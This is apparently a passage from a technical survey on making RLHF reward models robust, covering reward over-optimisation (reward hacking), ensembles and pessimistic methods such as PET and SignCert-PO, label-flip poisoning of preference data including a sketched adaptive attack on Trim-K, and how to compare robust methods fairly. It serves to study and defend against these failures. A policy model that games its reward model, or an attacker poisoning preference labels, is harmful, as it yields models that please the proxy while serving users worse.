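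Zhang and colleagues (2019), who introduced the training method TRADES, split the error under attack into the ordinary error and the share of inputs that the model gets right but an attacker can make it get wrong. TRADES penalises both, with a setting that controls the balance between them. In the paper's extreme example, inputs lie along a line divided into narrow stripes with alternating labels, and an attacker can move any input into the next stripe. The perfect classifier has no ordinary error but fails on every input under attack, while a classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time with or without an attack.

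Mangal and colleagues reply that real classes aren't arranged in narrow stripes. Suppose an attacker can move an input by at most ε, and inputs with different labels are always more than 2ε apart. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest correctly labeled input then classifies every input correctly, even after an attack. The attack moves the input at most ε from its own class and leaves it more than ε from any other, so the answer doesn't change. This shows that a suitable classifier exists, but training on a limited number of examples may not find it.

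For reward models, the classes are the two possible orders of a pair, and near-ties violate the assumption. If both responses may be changed and the permitted changes can turn them into the same text, the pair cannot be certified for any reward model, because that text would have to score higher than itself. This can happen, for example, when two answers differ only in that one says "about seven minutes" and the other says "roughly seven minutes". Pathmanathan and Huang's reward models agreed with only 63% to 69% of held-out labels, which suggests that many pairs in those datasets are close or noisy.

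Near-ties limit certified accuracy but don't by themselves reduce clean accuracy. If 30% of pairs can be rewritten into identical texts, a model might still order every original pair correctly while certifying at most 70% of them. The errors an attacker causes on the other 30% may also do little harm, since the two answers in each pair are nearly equal in quality. Jia and colleagues found a similar pattern in film reviews, where only 14% of successful attacks on the certified network involved a review it had originally classified with more than 70% confidence.

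Answers with similar wording can differ greatly in quality, however. One medical answer may recommend 5 milligrams of a drug and another 50. If the permitted rewritings include swapping those numbers, a model with a small L has to give the two answers almost the same score. It can still score the correct dose higher, but by at most L, so a policy would earn little extra reward for giving it. The developer would have to exclude numbers from the permitted changes, along with negations and anything else that can reverse the meaning of an answer.

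## A policy that exploits the reward model's errors

A reward model overrates some responses even when annotators are honest, the data is clean and nobody rewrites responses to fool it, and policy training finds those responses. As training goes on, more of the gain in score tends to come from overrated responses, and the score can keep rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. Most of the limits in the earlier threat models don't apply here, because the training algorithm can produce any text and receives a score for everything it tries.

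### The gold-model test

Measuring over-optimisation with people is expensive because they have to judge new responses at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimised policies against the proxies. They then scored each policy's responses with the gold model to measure how the "true" reward had changed.

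The gold score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

d(a − b × d) for best-of-N sampling

d(a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-N gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and is back to zero when d is 5. The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling is log N − (N − 1)/N, so reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt and losing the whole gain takes about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such brake, since each step starts from the policy that the last one produced.

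Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data on up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at any given KL distance, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

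Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

The gold model is itself only a reward model. If both it and the proxy overrate confident answers, a policy that learns to sound confident will appear to improve. The test measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but it doesn't measure whether those labels match what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work.

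### Why the gold score falls

Random scoring errors aren't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 3 points above average then has an expected true reward 1.5 points above average. Selecting for higher scores still raises the expected true reward, but only half as much as it raises the score.

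Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher, however long they are. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, even though extra length no longer helps at that point.

### Distance as a budget

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move, given the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that uses M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K can improve on the reference policy's average reward by at most

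σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further gains nothing, because the comparisons contain no more information to use. Raising M from 3,000 to 300,000 increases log M from 8.0 to 12.6, so a hundred times as much data justifies a KL budget only about 1.6 times as large and raises the achievable gain by about a quarter.

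They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-N sampling with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward grew with M, and √log M explained 99.2% of the variation. Log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely separates the two, but √M explained only 80.3%.

The theorem doesn't show that exceeding the budget does harm, because the proxy in its proof lacks errors that real proxies have. That proxy always gives the average true reward implied by the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward.

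Half of the proof also gives a rough certificate, though Aouad and colleagues don't present it as one. The limit of σ√(2K) doesn't depend on the reward model, and the same argument limits losses as well as gains. If the true rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed, no error in the reward model can make a policy within a KL divergence of K worse than the reference by more than σ√(2K) on average. This limit is two standard deviations for K = 2 and about 14 for K = 100, which guarantees almost nothing. Assuming a normal distribution also excludes rare, disastrously bad responses from the analysis, and those may be what the developer most wants to prevent.

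### Ensembles and shared errors

Another defence is to train several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) considers three ways to combine their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. If a response deserves a score of 1.1 but three models give it 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0, the average is 1.73, so the policy can still exploit one model's error. The lowest score is 1.0, and the average minus half the variance is 1.33.

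*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* argues that using the ensemble's lowest score prevents over-optimisation as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response. If the models' scores share a common zero point, this condition guarantees that the true reward is at least as high as the lowest score. But the true reward can still fall during training. If one response has a lowest score of 0 and a true reward of 5, and another has a lowest score of 1 and a true reward of 2, the policy will move from the better response to the worse one.

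If all three models overrate a response, the ensemble doesn't help. Scores of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 for a response that deserves −1 have a low variance and a high minimum. Models trained on the same comparisons can easily share an error, because any misleading pattern in the data can affect all of them. Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between models. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of models removes at most half of the error variance.

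Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared reward model ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Both did better than single reward models, and varying the pretraining seed helped more. But policies still exploited errors that all members of an ensemble shared.

Pretraining several language models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts several linear scoring layers on one language model and uses the lowest score. Sharing the language model saves memory, but the members may then make more of the same mistakes. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters (small sets of trainable weights added to a shared model) resisted reward hacking better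 than ensembles of linear layers.

### When pessimism only makes a policy timid

Taking the lowest score is a form of pessimism, and it helps only if it lowers the scores of overrated responses more than those of good ones. Suppose a good answer correctly scores 2, while a bad answer scores 3 but should score 0. Subtracting one point from both doesn't change the gap between them, so it doesn't change the training. Halving both scores makes the policy move less, but still toward the bad answer. The order reverses only if the bad answer loses more than one point beyond what the good answer loses.

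Ono and colleagues analyse a common form of pessimism, which assumes the reward model's final layer may be wrong by up to ε and trains the policy against the single worst error. They prove that this subtracts ε times the length of the policy's average feature vector from its expected reward. The penalty doesn't depend on which responses have reliable scores. If reward is measured relative to the reference policy, the penalty becomes ε times the distance between the two policies' average features. Like a KL penalty, this discourages the policy from moving away from the reference, whether the new responses are better or worse.

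### Reward-Robust RLHF: mixing nominal and worst-case reward

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that optimising only the worst case tends to give mediocre results everywhere. They maximise a mixture:

λ × (performance under a nominal reward) + (1 − λ) × (performance under the worst plausible reward)

Both terms include the usual KL penalty. With λ = 1, this is ordinary RLHF, and with λ = 0 it is purely pessimistic.

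The plausible rewards come from five scoring heads on a shared model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each head gives a mean and a standard deviation for the response's score. The nominal reward is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation. If that head gives 1.2, the lowest-scoring head gives 0.4 and λ is 0.6, the policy receives 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.88.

They trained policies for 800 steps at six values of λ and tested them on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, arithmetic and reading. After 200 steps, average accuracy was 0.99% higher than with ordinary RLHF for λ = 0.4 and 1.40% higher for λ = 0.6. After 800 steps, the gains were 2.42% and 2.03%. The gap grew partly because the policy trained with ordinary RLHF got worse on some benchmarks, including one of school mathematics problems.

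These benchmarks have correct answers, so the gains don't depend on another reward model's scores. But the benchmarks measure whether training preserved the model's abilities, and a policy could pass them while flattering users or padding its answers.

The experiment doesn't isolate how much robustness lowers clean performance, which would require a reward model with few errors to exploit. The closest evidence compares training on the lowest score with training on the highest. Training on the lowest score slowed early progress on some tasks but gave better results on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

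Yan and colleagues also explain why pessimism can be safe even when the scores are meaningless. If every response gets the same reward, no response has an advantage over another, so the reward doesn't change the policy. Taking the lowest of several random scores brings training closer to this case because the lowest score varies less than a single score. With five independent standard normal scores, the lowest has a standard deviation of 0.67, compared with 1 for a single score. After 200 steps of training in their experiment, performance had fallen most with a single random score, less with the lowest of five and least with a constant reward. In this test, pessimism protects the policy by making it learn less, which helps only if the starting policy is already good.

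### PET: lowering the scores of best-of-n winners

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into a single reward model. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), starts with an ordinary reward model and looks for one that minimises

(average score of the best-of-n policy − average score of the reference policy) + c × (prediction loss on the comparisons)

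The best-of-n policy selects responses using the reward model being trained. At each step, PET draws n responses to a prompt and lowers the highest score among them relative to the reference policy's. The prediction loss limits how far scores can fall. Lowering a high score that the comparisons support makes the predictions worse, while a score that is high by an accident of training can fall with little effect on them. PET can therefore lower the scores of overrated responses more than those of good ones, as long as the comparisons contain evidence that separates the two.

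The theorem behind PET guarantees that best-of-n sampling does nearly as well with the exact solution as with any other reward model, if the data covers the responses that the other model would select. It assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. The guarantee is weak for realistic numbers. With rewards between −3 and 3, 100,000 comparisons, a coverage coefficient of 1 and a complexity term of only 10, the bound on lost reward is 5.4, while the largest possible loss is 6.

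Xu and colleagues tested PET on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. They used Pythia-1B for every model except the judge, a larger language model that compared each policy's summaries with the human ones. With best-of-64 sampling, PET raised the win rate, the share of summaries judged better than the human ones, from 32.0% to 39.2%. With 16, 32 and 128 samples, it raised the win rate by 2.6 to 9.8 points.

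They then trained policies by reinforcement learning, with and without a KL penalty:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL divergence with penalty | KL divergence without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 9.2 | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 40.8% | 11.6 | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, but the one trained on PET didn't. With the penalty, PET did 4.2 points worse, its clearest drawback, because the penalty and PET together made the policy too cautious. With each reward model in its better setting, the win rates were 40.8% and 40.2%, so on this measure PET replaced the KL penalty without improving much on it. In a separate test on film reviews, where the model that labeled the comparisons also judged the results, PET scored 98.3%, against 91.8% for ordinary training with the penalty and 95.0%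 for DPO.

The PET policy reached a KL divergence of 114 and still wrote good summaries, so a large divergence allows harm but doesn't guarantee it. But the theorem doesn't cover this policy. PET trained the reward model against best-of-64 sampling, whose KL divergence is only about 3.2. These experiments are the only evidence that the reward model remains reliable at a much larger divergence.

### SignCert-PO: checking the direction of each update

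Ono and colleagues' method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts how much the policy learns from each response. It builds on Dr.GRPO, a training algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt, eight in the main experiments. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An error in the advantage's sign therefore makes the policy learn the opposite of what it should, while an error in its size changes how fast the policy learns.

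The reward model's final layer multiplies a response's features by a set of weights. Changing those weights by a vector of length ε can change the advantage by at most ε times the distance between the response's features and the group's average features. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

radius = |advantage| / distance from the group mean

This is a certified radius in the style of randomized smoothing, with the final layer's weights in place of the input. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by

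weight = 1 − ε/radius

The table shows three responses at a distance of 2 from the group mean, with ε = 0.1:

| Advantage | Radius | Weight | Advantage used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.05 | −1 | 0.1 |

The first response keeps most of its influence. The second scored slightly above average, but training now makes it less likely. Training reinforces the third even though the reward model scored it below average, so the method isn't pessimistic in the usual sense.

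Ono and colleagues set ε in each batch so that a chosen share of responses, from 10% to 50%, get negative weights. The updates for those responses go against the reward model's sign. A share of 40% worked best for their smallest policy on TL;DR.

### Results against each baseline

The experiments compared SignCert-PO with four other methods on TL;DR and AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. Dr.GRPO is ordinary training with a KL penalty. UWO uses three reward models and penalises disagreement between them. BSPO discourages responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. AdvPO, introduced in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), estimates uncertainty from one reward model's last layer to avoid the memory and computation that an ensemble needs.

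The figures are the percentages of responses that the gold model preferred to the dataset's reference responses:

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
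| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings. Its lead was large for Pythia 1B and for the smaller Qwen model on AlpacaFarm, where ordinary training left the policy worse than before. In the other three wins, it led by one to three points, about as much as results vary between runs. In the sixth setting, Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR, it finished 12.3 points behind BSPO and slightly behind Dr.GRPO.

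The ensemble did worse than Dr.GRPO in all four TL;DR settings. Its members were smaller than the other methods' reward models, but using three full-sized ones with Pythia 1B didn't help. In one example, the resulting policy summarised a post about a relationship mostly by repeating the word "help".

The 39-point lead over Dr.GRPO with Pythia 1B partly reflects when training stopped. Dr.GRPO reached 55.8% at its best point, compared with 62.1% for SignCert-PO. Stopping there would have closed most of the gap, but a developer without a gold model wouldn't know when to stop. The researchers also chose every method's settings by its gold-model win rate on the evaluation prompts, which such a developer couldn't do.

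The gold model for the smaller policies is a later version of the reward model that failed eight of ten chat tests in Zang and colleagues' audit. However, the result doesn't depend on that gold model alone. When Gemma-3-27B judged the same Pythia 1B policies, the win rates were lower but the order was the same, with 43.7% for SignCert-PO, 25.1% for AdvPO and 13.3% for Dr.GRPO.

SignCert-PO takes no longer to run than Dr.GRPO, so its main drawback is that it performs worse when its caution is unnecessary. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on TL;DR, raising the share of negative weights from 10% to 50% lowered the win rate from 66.0% to 53.6%. Over the same range, the reward model's average accuracy on the policy's own responses rose from 67.1% to 71.7%. The policy kept to responses that the reward model judged more reliably but missed better ones.

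When the same model's proxy was trained on at least five times as many comparisons, Dr.GRPO reached about 95%, and SignCert-PO at its best setting was one or two points higher. With Pythia 1B and 20 times as many comparisons, the proxy overfitted, and SignCert-PO reached 43% to 56%, depending on the setting, while Dr.GRPO reached 64%.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate guarantees that a response's advantage keeps its sign if only the final layer's weights change, and by less than the radius. A smaller change can flip the sign if it affects the whole network. Ono and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, the radius for the whole network is never larger than the radius for the final layer. The final-layer radius is easy to compute and still informative, since it had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often signs stayed the same under random changes to the whole model.

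The proof does not refer to human preferences. The preference models of Bai and colleagues strongly favoured a fluent answer with the wrong number of presidential electors. An error like that gives the answer a large advantage, and therefore a large radius unless its features are also unusual. In the small example that Ono and colleagues built to illustrate the method, overrated responses do have unusual features and small radii. In their language-model experiments, however, distance from the group mean varied little, and low weights went mostly to responses with scores close to the average.

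They tested a simpler version that ignores distance and weights responses only by the size of the advantage. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, it reached 54.3%, which is 85% of the improvement that SignCert-PO made over Dr.GRPO. Most of the benefit therefore came from discounting or reversing the smallest advantages. Both versions would leave most of the weight on an error that the reward model makes confidently and consistently.

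## Measuring the trade-off on common terms

Reported results for robust methods include a 60% win rate for SignCert-PO, a divergence of 0.018 for Trim-K and 6.1 certified tokens for a vote of OLMo-1B copies. These results can't be ranked on a common scale because they differ in units, attackers and assumptions.

| Threat | What the figures measure | Budget | Main assumptions of the guarantee | Model scale |
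|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | Average reward, win rate | Flip rate, up to 40% in tests | Independent flips at a known rate, log-linear policy | Language models up to 8 billion parameters, outside the proof |
| Hostile label flips | Distance between weights, divergence from the clean policy | K flips, up to 30% of labels | Log-linear policy, bounded training region, K not too low | 384 trainable weights |
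| Arbitrary tampering | Tokens that cannot change or turn harmful | Up to 9 examples with 20 copies | Repeatable training, untouched pretraining | 20 copies of models with 1 to 4 billion parameters |
| Adaptive attackers | Long-run average loss | 1% to 5% of incoming items | Honest data that doesn't drift, limited item size | Linear model with 31 weights |
| Strategic annotators | Lost welfare, gain from lying | One annotator with any false weights | Rewards linear in features, one policy for everyone, no payments | No experiments |
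| Rewritten responses | Certified accuracy, pair accuracy | A list of permitted changes | Permitted changes preserve quality | Certificates for text classifiers, measurements on reward models up to 340 billion parameters |
| Policy exploiting errors | Win rate, sign of each advantage | Size of the error in the last layer's weights | The other layers are correct | Policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters |

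Budgets set at the same percentage can also differ in size, because 5% of a fixed dataset is a fixed number of labels, while 5% of a live stream grows as more labels arrive.

Some units can be converted into others, but only loosely. The limit of 9.5 percentage points implied by Trim-K's divergence of 0.018 also applies to the change in any win rate computed on the same candidate responses. For undefended DPO under the targeted attack, the limit is 38 points. The conversion gives no lower limit on the change. A fair comparison therefore requires training both methods on the same data, exposing them to the same attacker and comparing the same kind of result.

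### A curve for each method

Most robust methods have a setting that controls their caution, such as the number of deleted pairs, the number of shards or the strength of a penalty. Comparing two methods at one setting each can mislead. Suppose a developer trains reward models with two invented methods, P and Q, at three settings. Each cell gives clean pair accuracy, then accuracy certified against 50 flipped labels:

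| Setting | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 79% / 52% | 77% / 45% |
| Medium | 76% / 60% | 75% / 62% |
| Strong | 72% / 63% | 71% / 68% |

On the light settings, P has higher clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy. On the strong settings, Q's clean accuracy is one point lower than P's, but its certified accuracy is five points higher. If we plot clean accuracy against certified accuracy and join the points for each method, the two trade-off curves cross. At 77% clean accuracy, certified accuracy is about 57% for P and 45% for Q. At 75%, it is about 61% for P and 62% for Q. Which method is better depends on how much clean accuracy the developer can give up.

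The curve should leave out any setting that another setting beats on both measures, such as using 1,000 related words per word, which lowered both kinds of accuracy on film reviews. Each curve applies to only one budget, so a developer who is unsure whether to expect 50 flips or 500 needs two curves.

No published work on reward models seems to plot such a curve for a neural network, but image classification offers a rough one. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the leading methods for certified image classifiers under the same conditions. One method, MTL-IBP, minimises

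(1 − τ) × (loss under a simulated attack) + τ × (highest loss that interval bounds allow)

With τ = 0 this is adversarial training, known as PGD after the attack it uses. With τ = 1 it is interval training (IBP), similar to what Jia and colleagues did for synonyms. The table gives results on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 2 steps out of 255:

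| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Gap between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% | About 72 points |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28 points |
| IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11 points |

The mixture beats pure interval training on both clean and certified accuracy, even though pure interval training puts all the weight on the certificate. The three points don't quite form a single trade-off curve, because Mao and colleagues tuned the other settings separately for each method.

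### Attacks and certificates as two limits

An attack test and a certificate together bound the damage from the worst possible attack. For the MTL-IBP classifier, the worst attack within the budget lowers accuracy by at least 11.1 points (78.82 − 67.69) and at most 14.4 (78.82 − 64.41). The exact loss within this 3.3-point range is unknown, but a better attack would narrow the range from below and a better proof would narrow it from above.

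The PGD classifier's certified accuracy is about zero because the verification program could not prove anything about the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. The classifier's true worst-case accuracy could be 70% or 10%. PGD does better than MTL-IBP under attack but far worse on certified accuracy, so these results don't settle which is more robust.

A small gap isn't a sign of quality. IBP's is the smallest in the table, and IBP also has the lowest accuracy under attack.

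Comparing one method's certificate with another method's measured result can reverse a ranking. Take two more invented reward models, both with 76% clean accuracy and both facing 50 flipped labels:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the strongest attack | 70% | 66% |
| Certified accuracy | 62% | 55% |

C scores higher than D in both rows. But if C's developers publish only the certificate and D's publish only the attack test, a reader sees 62% for C and 66% for D and picks D. The certificate gives a lower bound on C's true accuracy, while the attack test gives an upper bound on D's. Even the full table doesn't prove that C is better, because the two models' possible ranges overlap between 62% and 66%.

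Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's accuracy under the worst attack, and accuracy measured under a particular attack is an upper bound. Comparing a certified result with a measured one therefore shows which model is more robust only when the first model's certified accuracy is higher than the second's measured accuracy. On handwritten digits with a larger attack budget, a certified method called TAPS had a certified accuracy of 93.95%, and the PGD classifier scored 93.83% under attack. The TAPS classifier is therefore more robust to the worst attack on those test images, and attacks discovered later cannot change that result.

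### Performance as interference grows

A degradation curve plots performance against the amount of interference, starting from none. Its height at zero includes the clean cost, and its slope shows how much each further unit of interference hurts. The curve may also have a point of collapse, where the slope suddenly steepens. An average over several levels hides all of this:

| Labels flipped | Method X | Method Y |
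|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 74% |
| 10% | 74% | 71% |
| 20% | 73% | 67% |
| 30% | 52% | 62% |
| Average | 68.5% | 68.5% |

X is the better choice for a developer who is confident that no more than 20% of labels are wrong. Y is safer when that limit is a guess, because its performance declines gradually as more labels are wrong. Tests at these four levels can't show whether X collapses at 21% or at 29%, so a large drop between two levels is a reason to test more levels between them.

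In the targeted attacks on Stanford Human Preferences, the measured divergence of undefended DPO rose by 0.0038 for each percentage point of labels flipped between 5% and 30%. The divergence of Trim-K with the penalty rose about a tenth as much. Neither method collapsed by 30%.

A certified curve has a different shape, because it ends at the largest budget the proof covers. With 20 voting copies, certified performance drops to zero between nine changes and ten. The drop comes from the proof's limit, and the system may be almost as reliable at ten changes as at nine. Only attack tests can show what happens beyond the budget, so they should continue well past it.

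### Equal averages and different worst groups

Accuracy also varies between kinds of prompts or users, and it can be low for a small group without much effect on the average. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) changes DPO to protect it when people's preferences or prompts after deployment differ from the training data. It gives more weight to groups with a high loss, trains on slightly altered internal representations of prompts, and penalises large implicit reward gaps.

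Yang and colleagues tested the method on short social-media texts. A classifier scored generated continuations for fear and anger, and the preferred continuation in each pair was the one with the higher mixture of the two scores. A clustering algorithm then sorted the pairs by content into six groups, the largest with 40% of the pairs and the smallest with 3%. The table gives pair accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over three training runs. WDPO is one of the older methods for handling shifts in preferences that they also tested.

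| Method | Average | Worst group | Average, equal-sized groups | Worst group, equal-sized groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87% | 77.78% | 81.80% | 76.15% |
| WDPO | 84.87% | 84.13% | 82.72% | 78.90% |
| TPO, group weighting only | 84.90% | 77.27% | 82.96% | 76.76% |
| TPO, all three parts | 86.95% | 85.12% | 84.61% | 81.65% |

DPO and the full TPO differ by 0.08 points in average accuracy and by 7.34 points in the worst group. Similarly, WDPO and group weighting alone differ by 0.03 points on average accuracy and by almost seven points in the worst group. If the worst group holds 3% of the test pairs, raising its accuracy by 7.34 points raises the average by only 0.22.

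Group weighting alone, the part of TPO aimed at weak groups, left worst-group accuracy slightly below DPO's. Altering the prompts helped more, giving a worst-group accuracy of 83.77%.

The exact size of TPO's lead is uncertain. Making the groups equal in size should change the average but not each group's accuracy, yet accuracy in the worst group fell by more than five points for WDPO and by 3.5 for TPO. This is probably because the two tests contain different comparisons and some groups are small. In a test set of 2,000 pairs, a group with a 3% share has only 60 pairs, which gives a standard error of about five points at 80% accuracy. Retraining with new random seeds doesn't reduce that error if the test pairs stay the same. TPO was still 5.5 points ahead of DPO in the worst group of the equal-sized test, so some of the lead is probably real.

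With Llama-3.2-1B, DPO had no very weak group. TPO's worst group was 1.4 points better than DPO's in the ordinary test and almost level in the equal-sized one (83.50% against 83.44%). These are measured accuracies, so they don't bound accuracy under shifts that Jian and Yang didn't test. The groups are also clusters of similar texts, whereas a test of fairness between annotators would need groups of people.

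### Controls for a fair comparison

A method with several parts should be compared with a baseline that has all the same parts except one. Most of the protection that regularised Trim-K gave against the targeted attack came from the penalty, but without such a control it would have seemed to come from trimming. When Yang and colleagues kept the penalty but deleted pairs at random, the divergence was only 0.009 higher, so choosing which pairs to delete accounts for about 5% of the total improvement.

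A fair comparison also requires methods to be tuned with equal care. Mao and colleagues found that published comparisons of certified training often quote old results for the baselines. On TinyImageNet, the published certified accuracies were 20.46% for SABR, a newer method, and 17.93% for CROWN-IBP, an older one. With the same training schedule, verification method and tuning effort, SABR reached 20.96% and CROWN-IBP reached 22.14%.

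The attacker should also be allowed to adapt to the defence. Mao and colleagues recount that many early defences without certificates failed once attackers did so. Yang and colleagues chose which labels to flip before any defence ran, so they didn't test an attack designed to beat Trim-K. Such an attacker would leave the 48,000 highest-scoring pairs alone, since Trim-K deletes them anyway, and flip 48,000 of the other 112,000. Flipped pairs would then make up 43% of the training data, compared with 25% in the targeted attack that Yang and colleagues ran. Each flip would have less effect, so only a test could show which attack does more harm.

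Experiments usually give a defence the correct budget, which a developer rarely has. A useful test includes budgets that are too low and too high, and also runs the defence on clean data. Baselines should be tested the same way. Jian and Yang flipped up to 40% of labels but tuned rDPO only over assumed flip rates of 1%, 10% and 20%. If the true rate is 40% and the assumed rate is 20%, a third of the labels still act as if flipped after the correction. rDPO still did best against random flips. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the clearest preferences, Dr.DPO did well at low rates and TPO did best at higher ones, so the winner of a test at a single rate would have depended on the rate chosen. Jian and Yang tuned every method on clean validation data, which a developer under attack may not have.

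Repeated runs show whether a difference exceeds chance. Over ten random choices of flipped labels, the mean divergence was 0.041 for DPO, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and 0.039 for Trim-K, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The gap is smaller than Trim-K's standard deviation, so it is only weak evidence that trimming helps against random flips. The main targeted-attack results come from one fixed attack, so the close ranking of WDPO, KLDPO and regularised Trim-K might change under a different attack.

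A sound reward model given ten independent tests at the 5% level has a 40% chance of failing at least one. Zang and colleagues adjust their significance tests for this in their audit of reward models. They also reject a model only if the drop in confidence is both statistically significant and larger than a margin that the user sets. The margin matters because a large test can detect trivial changes. With 10,000 pairs, an average drop of a fiftieth of a standard deviation is roughly enough to be significant.

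### From benchmark score to policy

The last control is to train a policy and test it, because RewardBench 2 scores separate good reward models poorly. Here are four reward models that Malik and colleagues built on the same family of language models as the policy, Tulu 8B:

| RewardBench 2 score | Policy after reinforcement learning | Best-of-N sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 68.7 | 59.8 | 52.4 |
| 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
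| 64.8 | 59.9 | 51.7 |
| 60.0 | 59.5 | 53.6 |

The benchmark scores span 8.7 points, while the trained policies' scores span only 0.9. In best-of-N sampling, the reward model with the lowest benchmark score came second. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, but a robust training method that lowers the benchmark score by three or four points may not visibly worsen the policy.

The benchmark is better at detecting bad reward models. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained some on flipped preferences, and these scored poorly. But the benchmark can miss a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, which may involve the training prompts as well as the language model family. Benchmark scores were also less closely related to results on IFEval, which tests instruction following, and PopQA, which tests factual knowledge. Results on those two tasks were also less closely related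 to results on other tasks.

*Personalized RewardBench* reports low correlations between benchmark and policy rankings, but its experiments used a policy with only half a billion parameters, a size chosen so that differences between policies would reflect the reward models. A stronger policy might find errors in the reward models that this one couldn't, so the correlations may not hold for larger systems.

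The ranking of DPO methods also depends on the measure. Jian and Yang compared seven methods on pair accuracy with Llama-3.2-1B, and Dr.DPO had the worst average rank. When they trained the same model on general instructions, Dr.DPO scored highest on four of six standard benchmarks, ahead of DPO, WDPO and TPO. The training data differed and most of the gaps were small, but pair accuracy on one dataset would have been a poor reason to reject Dr.DPO.

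A benchmark of clean comparisons also doesn't measure how well a reward model avoids errors that appear only during policy training, and avoiding those errors was the main benefit of Adv-RM's adversarial training. A developer with enough computing power for only a few policy runs could use a benchmark to discard the weak reward models, then train a policy with each remaining one, once on clean data and once under the expected attack.

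## Choosing by threat and stakes

Suppose a robust method loses c compared with ordinary training when nobody attacks, and saves g when somebody does. If the probability of an attack is p, the expected cost is (1 − p)c and the expected saving is pg. The method pays for itself when

p > c/(c + g)

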